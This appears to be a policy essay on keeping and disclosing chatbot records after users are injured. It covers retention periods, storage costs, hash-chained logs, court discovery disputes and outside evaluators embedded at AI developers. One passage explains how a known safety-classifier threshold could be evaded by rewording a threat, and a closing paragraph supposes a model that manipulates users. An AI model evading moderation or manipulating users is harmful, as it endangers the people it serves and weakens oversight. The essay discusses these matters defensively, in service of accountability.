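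Four years would cover Ohio's two-year limit for suing and the EU's three-year limit with time left over, although the EU period starts only when the person knows enough to sue. Ten years matches the AI Act's retention period for technical documentation. Developers should keep a copy of the weights by default, because some versions last only days and a hold can't bring back a version the developer has already erased.

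Researchers already commonly keep part of the small record. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them, stores the model, the time and the moderation results with each conversation, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). A developer would need to store a more exact version identifier than the model's name.

A message saying that an answer put someone in the hospital should trigger a hold on the account's records, but a thumbs-down shouldn't. Many severe flags are false alarms, so a hold based on a flag alone should expire. The Raines say their son's flags began by December 2024, and they sued the following August, so a one-year hold would have been long enough for them. Developers could avoid holds by raising the score that counts as severe, but an investigator could later see that they had done so if they had to keep every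 score, including the low ones.

This duty would not have saved Whitmer's conversation, because the developer heard of her injury only after the chat was gone. She would still get the version, the settings, any safety scores and proof that the session took place. With these she could test the right system, but not prove what it told her. Keeping every deleted chat for 90 days would have saved hers, but it would also override the wishes of everyone else who deletes one. It might be better for the deletion screen to offer a sealed copy to anyone who thinks the chat may have hurt them.

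### What the records would cost

Storage cost is the number of messages per day multiplied by the size of each record, the days of retention and the price of storage. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to the OpenAI figures in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 3.7 messages per person per day. A year later, ChatGPT had passed 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If people were still sending messages at the same rate, that would be about 3.7 billion messages a day.

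The number of messages each person sends may not have stayed constant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) says that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. An estimate of 5 billion messages a day allows for such an increase.

This estimate assumes that a small record takes 1 kilobyte and that the developer makes one for every message, although one per session would often be enough. The text of a question and its answer might take 10 kilobytes (about 1,600 words), or 100 kilobytes with web pages, files and reasoning. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges about $1 a month per terabyte for archive storage, which is slow to read. Storage that a computer can read immediately costs about $21 per terabyte at large volumes, according to prices listed by Toor, an executive at the storage company Cloudian.

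| What the developer keeps | Total stored | Yearly cost in an archive | Yearly cost with immediate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small record of every message, for four years | 7.3 petabytes | $87,000 | $1.8 million |
| Text of every chat, for one year | 18 petabytes | $217,000 | $4.6 million |
| Every chat with web pages, files and reasoning, for one year | 183 petabytes | $2.2 million | $46 million |

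OpenAI's main storage platform already holds more than 500 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), according to *OpenAI Details How It Scaled Habitat Storage* (2026), so the small records would add about 1.5%. They would come to 5 terabytes a day, while OpenAI's technical system logs come to petabytes a day, according to a case study by ClickHouse, a database company that supplies OpenAI.

Agents produce much more text than chats do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's model APIs handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At four bytes per token, a year of that traffic would fill 67 petabytes. Storing it would cost $17 million a year if it were kept immediately accessible, or $800,000 a year in an archive. These figures use list prices and leave out backup copies, indexes and security, which could multiply the totals several times. A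 company of Google's size could still afford to store this much data.

Storing model weights costs even less. One version of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Archiving 100 such versions for ten years would cost about $24,000.

Staff time costs much more than storage. If a developer receives 10,000 requests a year for records under a hold, and each takes six hours at $100 an hour to find the account, check who is asking and explain the fields, the work costs $6 million a year. Storing all of those accounts, at 10,000 exchanges each, costs about $250 a year. The six hours is an invented figure, but it would have to be more than 20,000 times too high for storage to cost more.

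How hard it is to retrieve and de-identify records depends on the request. Searching everyone's chats, as the newspapers wanted, is expensive, but one person's records are easy to find by account. If Whitmer is asking for her own chat, the developer doesn't need to remove her name from it. The Adams estate's request would take longer because someone would have to check what Stein-Erik Soelberg had written about other people.

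Staff costs are also a reason to start holds automatically. If one user in 1,000 set off a severe flag each year, ChatGPT would have a million holds. Storing those accounts would cost about $25,000 a year, but paying an employee to spend ten minutes on each would cost about $17 million.

Building the system could cost more than running it for the first year. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that preserving data for every user and product would take months of engineering. Twenty engineers working for a year at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, which a large developer can afford. Building record-keeping into a new product would cost less than adding it to an old one.

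### Making tampering visible

Preserved records are of limited use if the developer can change them unnoticed. A fingerprint, or hash, can help reveal changes. It is a short code calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 32 bytes, however long the file is. Changing even one capital letter produces a very different code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

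In a chained log, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone later changes a self-harm score in record 500, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes stored in record 501 and every record after it. A developer could do that easily because it controls the computers.

An outside time stamp closes this loophole. The developer sends the latest hash to an independent service, say every hour, and the service signs it together with the time. The service sees only the 32-byte hash, so it learns nothing about the chats. If the developer rewrites the chain afterward, the new version will not match the signed hash. The developer could still alter records added since the last signed hash, but it would rarely know so soon which ones would matter.

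When there are billions of records a day, software can instead combine their hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one hash covers the whole batch. An expert can then confirm that a record belongs to a batch of 5 billion using at most 33 other hashes, about 1 kilobyte of data, without seeing anyone else's record.

If Whitmer had exported her April chat before deleting it, a hash kept by the developer would stop the developer from claiming that she had edited the text. Her copy would have to be exact, so a screenshot would not work. Short messages create a privacy problem, because someone could hash thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each chat before hashing it, then deleting the number when the chat is deleted. The user's export would then have to include the number.

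A hash can't restore deleted text or show that a record was accurate when it was made. If a classifier gives a photograph of a noose a score of 0%, the chain preserves that incorrect score. It also can't reveal a record that the developer never entered, and numbering the sessions helps only if the developer numbers all of them. A receipt sent to the user's phone would be a better check because, like the confirmation on McGee's car computer, it would be outside the company's control.

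### Hard cases

Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved business customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their data by default. A hospital might want one because its prompts contain patients' records. If the developer kept only the small record, the hospital could keep the log and be required to preserve it after an injury. If both could delete everything, the injured patient would have no record of what happened. The agreements normally make an exception for storage that the law requires, so a new preservation law could override them unless lawmakers exempted them.

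Temporary chats are harder because people use them for the things they most want to keep private. A complaint could stop the developer from deleting any copy it still had. After routine deletion, only the small record should remain. That record could leave out the account name, as long as the user's device had a receipt that could be used to find the record.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the original developer usually doesn't see the conversations, so the duty to keep logs would have to fall on whoever runs the model as a service. A person who runs one on her own laptop has the only log, if the software makes one. But she can prove which version she used more easily than a ChatGPT user can, because she has the weights. The weights' hash would also show whether someone had modified the published file, though not whether the change caused the harm.

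A model built into a phone falls between the two. The developer may not receive the chats, but it can replace the model through an automatic update. The developer should archive each release, and the phone should save the version identifier with the conversation. The conversation would still be lost if the user lost the phone.

Small developers can afford the storage. A health chatbot with 10,000 users who write as often as ChatGPT's users would produce about 134 gigabytes of text a year, which costs about $37 a year to keep. But its founders probably don't have a lawyer to manage a legal hold or an engineer to build a chained log. The model's supplier could include tools for both in its standard software, and regulators could give small companies longer to answer requests. The small company should still keep its own logs in case the supplier destroys its copies, as the newspapers accuse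 OpenAI of doing with nearly all of its API logs.

When an agent's work involves several companies, none of them has the full record. If Whitmer's agent had ordered from the pharmacy, the agent's developer would have the reasoning trace, the pharmacy would have the order and a payment company would have the charge. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. The companies could attach a shared identifier to each task, and the first to receive a complaint could pass the hold on to the others.

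A forwarded hold can still arrive too late. If the pharmacy had rewritten its product page in May, a hold in July would preserve the wrong text, so the agent's developer should save each page as the agent received it.

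## Who should see the records, and under what conditions

Preserved records help Carol Whitmer only if someone outside the company can read them. She needs the records about herself, and her expert needs access to the system that answered her. A regulator needs records about many users at once, while the public can learn a lot from summaries.

### The user and the estate

A user should be able to get her own conversation, anything the memory feature added to it, the version identifier, and any flags or reviews on her account. The main danger is that someone else will pose as her to get them. A violent ex-husband who knew Whitmer's email password could request a year of chats in which she had discussed leaving him. The developer should therefore require more proof of identity than a login, notify the account holder, and wait a few days before sending anything. The wait does her little harm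 if the records are already under a hold.

An executor can ask for the records on behalf of a dead user, who may have told the chatbot things he hid from his family. A court could release the messages and flags that bear on the death and leave the rest sealed. If the account belonged to someone other than the person who died, as in Suzanne Adams's case, a judge should read the chats privately before releasing any.

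### How developers resist disclosure

Whitmer's own records could prove what the chatbot told her, but probably not that the model was defective. Cen and colleagues, who reviewed lawsuits over AI and older automated systems, write that developers respond in two ways when claimants ask for more. They argue that the claimant doesn't need the material, because a general description or the developer's own tests are enough or because a human made the real decision. Or they argue that disclosure would cost too much, reveal trade secrets or invade other people's privacy. A claimant can therefore need the records to justify asking for them, a problem the researchers call the "privatization of proof".

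Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software screens job applicants, for discrimination. His lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The court accepted this, although Workday's fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias. Whitmer's lawyer should therefore ask for any test of how the chatbot handles medicines, whatever the developer calls the test.

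Claims that records are too burdensome to produce also need checking. In a case over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the state agency proposed to produce records by opening each one on a screen, printing it and scanning the page. Opposing lawyers said a single database query would be enough. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without IT staff, but made clear that the agency could not base its estimate of the burden on the most burdensome method.

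### The TrueAllele rulings

Courts have disagreed most clearly over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Criminal defendants have asked for its source code so their experts can look for mistakes. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. It reasoned that the defense already understood the method from patents and articles, and that existing studies were enough to assess the program's reliability.

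In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order. The judges noted that Dr. Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers, and that either his company, Cybergenetics, or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. The version used in the case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited.

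The defense in *Pickett* could point to FST, a similar program. Reviewers who read FST's code found that it left out some of the DNA data, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. Neither the documentation nor the earlier studies had revealed this. *Pickett* seems the better decision, because a seller's study of an older version is little help in finding a mistake in the current one.

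Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Whitmer's chances should be better because TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, was an outside supplier in those criminal cases, and courts protect outsiders more than they protect a company that is being sued.

In all three cases where the defense won, it could cite mistakes that an independent review had found in comparable software. Reviewers could read FST's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its disclosure. Later claimants can therefore use what an earlier claimant's expert found, unless the protective order keeps those findings secret along with the code.

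The conditions of access can matter as much as the order granting it. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defense expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and no electronic devices. The expert would have faced an automatic $1 million liability for a breach and needed $3 million of insurance. The New Jersey court found these terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review.

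### What a court-appointed expert needs

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert and decide how the parties share the fee. A developer may be willing to show a neutral expert material that it would fight to keep from Whitmer's expert. But few people can evaluate a large model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. A jury may also be more likely to believe a mistake if it comes from a neutral expert than from a hired one, so both sides should see the test results and be able to question the expert.

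Cen and colleagues identify seven things that a developer usually has and a claimant lacks. The table applies them to Whitmer and gives examples of what might partly replace each one.

| Source of the imbalance | What Whitmer lacks | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version that answered her | Supervised questions to a preserved copy |
| Data | The material the model learned from | A search of that material for lisinopril and potassium |
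| Documentation | Test results and design decisions | An engineer's testimony |
| Logs | Her conversation and its safety scores | Reruns, which show only a tendency |
| Expertise | Someone who knows what to ask for | A neutral expert |
| Compute | Machines to run thousands of tests | Time on the developer's servers |
| Infrastructure | Software for running and analyzing tests | The developer's own tools |

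The researchers argue that one kind of access can often make up for another. For instance, if the developer won't release the model, good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests may answer the same question. This gives the two sides something to negotiate, but substitution works badly for logs, because nothing else records what Whitmer read.

Access to one item can also be useless without access to another. Teachers in Houston sued over a program that scored them on their students' test results. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but still could not reproduce a score, because each score depended on data about the other teachers and their students.

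### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges in such disputes. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has. Applied strictly, the second condition would reward developers for deleting records. If the developer had erased the only copy of Whitmer's conversation, it could argue that she should get none of the remaining records because they wouldn't prove her case. A judge should at least ask whether those records would prove part of it, such as the defect.

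The judge then weighs the benefit of access against its risk. The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by herself. The risk is what the developer could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The judge works out the same two figures for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim, and the request passes if:

benefit of requested access ÷ its risk ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ its risk

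Suppose Whitmer must at least be able to ask the right version of the chatbot her question, and she also wants her expert to examine the system prompt and the safety classifiers. The dollar figures below are invented.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| Requested, with a low estimate of risk | $2 million | $200,000 | 10 |
| Requested, with the developer's estimate | $2 million | $1 million | 2 |

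Her request passes under the low estimate, because 10 is more than 5, but fails under the developer's. The estimates could differ this much even if everyone agreed that a leak would cost $20 million, because a 1% chance of a leak gives an expected cost of $200,000 and a 5% chance gives $1 million. The request passes only if the chance is no more than 2%, and nobody can measure the chance of a leak that precisely.

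The formula protects her against general exaggeration. If the developer doubled both risks, the ratios would fall to 5 and 2.5, and she would still pass. The access she wants is worth four times as much as the minimum, so it may carry up to four times the risk. A judge can probably decide whether showing an expert the system prompt is four times as dangerous as letting her query the model, even if the dollar amounts are guesses. The developer still has an incentive to exaggerate the risk of the larger request alone.

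The developer knows its own security best, so it should first estimate, under oath, the possible loss from a leak and, separately, how likely a leak is. A neutral expert should check both estimates, and the judge should decide. The developer should also be required to state which precautions it assumed, since an expert who works on the developer's premises is less likely to leak a file than one who takes it home.

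The benefit is also hard to measure. A large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so replacement cost makes access to its weights look very valuable, even to someone who needs only its answers. Cen and colleagues expect most requests for weights to fail, but their formula doesn't guarantee it. Replacement cost also can't measure the value of Whitmer's conversation to her, because she couldn't recreate it at any price. Cen and colleagues don't base the benefit on the chance of winning, because nobody knows it in advance. A judge could still ask how directly a record bears on something Whitmer has to prove.

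If the request passes, the developer can propose an alternative, such as a secure testing room or disclosure in stages. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not worsen the ratio of benefit to risk.

### Trade secrets, privacy and evasion

Some trade secrets deserve protection. A competitor could use leaked weights immediately, and a court order couldn't erase its knowledge of a training method. Protective orders reduce this danger, and supervised testing reduces it further because the files stay on site. But the developer shouldn't be able to watch Whitmer's expert choose each question, because it would learn her legal strategy. A neutral supervisor could keep the record of the tests instead.

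If a developer considers even this too risky, it can accept an adverse inference, which allows the jury to assume that the hidden material would have hurt the developer's case. The Houston judge reasoned similarly that the remedy for secret scoring was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact." The inference has to cover what the record could have proved. If the missing tests would have shown that the chatbot overlooked drug interactions and how often it did so, it is not enough for the jury to assume that the chatbot was defective in some way. The EU's presumption for non-disclosure is similarly limited because it covers only the defect.

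A developer might also rather lose a modest case than show an expert a fault that affects thousands of people. The fault would stay secret, and the next injured user would have to start again. Judges should be more reluctant to accept an inference in place of the records when other users may still be in danger.

Other people's privacy is a strong objection to a request for everyone's chats, but a weak one to a request for the claimant's own. A judge needs to consider the requests that fall in between. The Michigan agency cited confidentiality laws when it refused to hand over the files of affected claimants and a list of about 44,000 of them, but the court ordered it to produce both. The claimants in that case needed the list of names to find out how the system treated people in general. Whitmer's expert would not need names to learn whether other users had complained about salt substitutes.

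Disclosing safety thresholds could help people evade review. Suppose a developer sends messages to a human reviewer if they score above 0.80 for planned violence. Someone who knew the threshold and could score their own text could reword a threat until it scored 0.79. OpenAI's Moderation API already provides scores, so if ChatGPT's own classifiers are similar, the threshold may be one of the few things an attacker is missing.

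A family needs to know whether each message crossed the threshold and what the developer did next, but rarely needs the threshold itself. The developer could give the family those answers and show the scores only to an expert under a protective order, since anyone who saw both the scores and the answers could work out the threshold. The developer may have changed the threshold by the time of a trial anyway, which would make the old one of little use to an attacker.

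### Regulators and the public

Michigan also shows that a public body can find widespread errors that individuals can't. For almost two years, the state's system accused people of fraud without any human involvement, and the accused could not see the basis for the decision. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud, whereas a claimant with her complete file could have shown only that the system was wrong about her.

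To oversee a chatbot's safety, a regulator would need injury complaints, flags and test results for every version, usually without users' names. It might ignore these records, keep them secret from the people they concern or lose them to hackers. It might also pass them to the police, which would give people good reason to stop asking chatbots about drugs or immigration. The law should limit the regulator to safety work and require it to tell an injured user that it has a file on her case and let her see the part about her.

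The public needs dated notices of model changes, the number of reported injuries for each version with some measure of how many people used it, and an explanation of what the developer fixed. It doesn't need anyone's chats. Even a short summary can identify someone. Whitmer's coworkers would recognize Whitmer from a description of a 61-year-old bookkeeper from Ohio whose heart stopped on May 20, so the regulator should publish an age range and a month.

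Developers' summaries can be technically accurate but misleading. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure than two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

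### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Chatbots have no independent accident investigator, but in the fall of 2026 two developers began bringing outside assessors into their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October so that outsiders could examine evidence it considers too sensitive to publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

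OpenAI followed on November 16 with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, their raw reasoning and selected tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they may see more, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

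*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule would severely hamper an injury investigation, because an employee's reason for closing a flagged account may exist only in that employee's memory.

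Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. In a harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued before METR's team moved in that the team was too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on permission that the company could withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The dependence on permission seems the more serious weakness for injured users, because a company has most reason to withdraw access when an investigator finds evidence that could cause it to lose a lawsuit.

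So far, none of these groups appears to have the job of investigating injuries to users. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with the risk that developers lose control of their models. These are reasonable priorities for a few experts, but Whitmer could not ask any of them to look up her account, and they would have no duty to tell her if they came across it.

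An injury investigator could still adopt some of the arrangements, such as the secure workspace and the public list of refused requests. It would also need a legal right to enter after a serious injury, the freedom to choose its own staff, access to the user's account with her permission, and a duty to give her its findings.

The assessments may help claimants indirectly. A developer that lets outsiders read its models' raw reasoning on its premises will find it harder to persuade a judge that giving a court's expert the same access would be a million-dollar risk. Transluce's full report will also go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it describes a tendency to manipulate users, someone harmed by the same model in 2027 could request it in discovery to show what the company knew.
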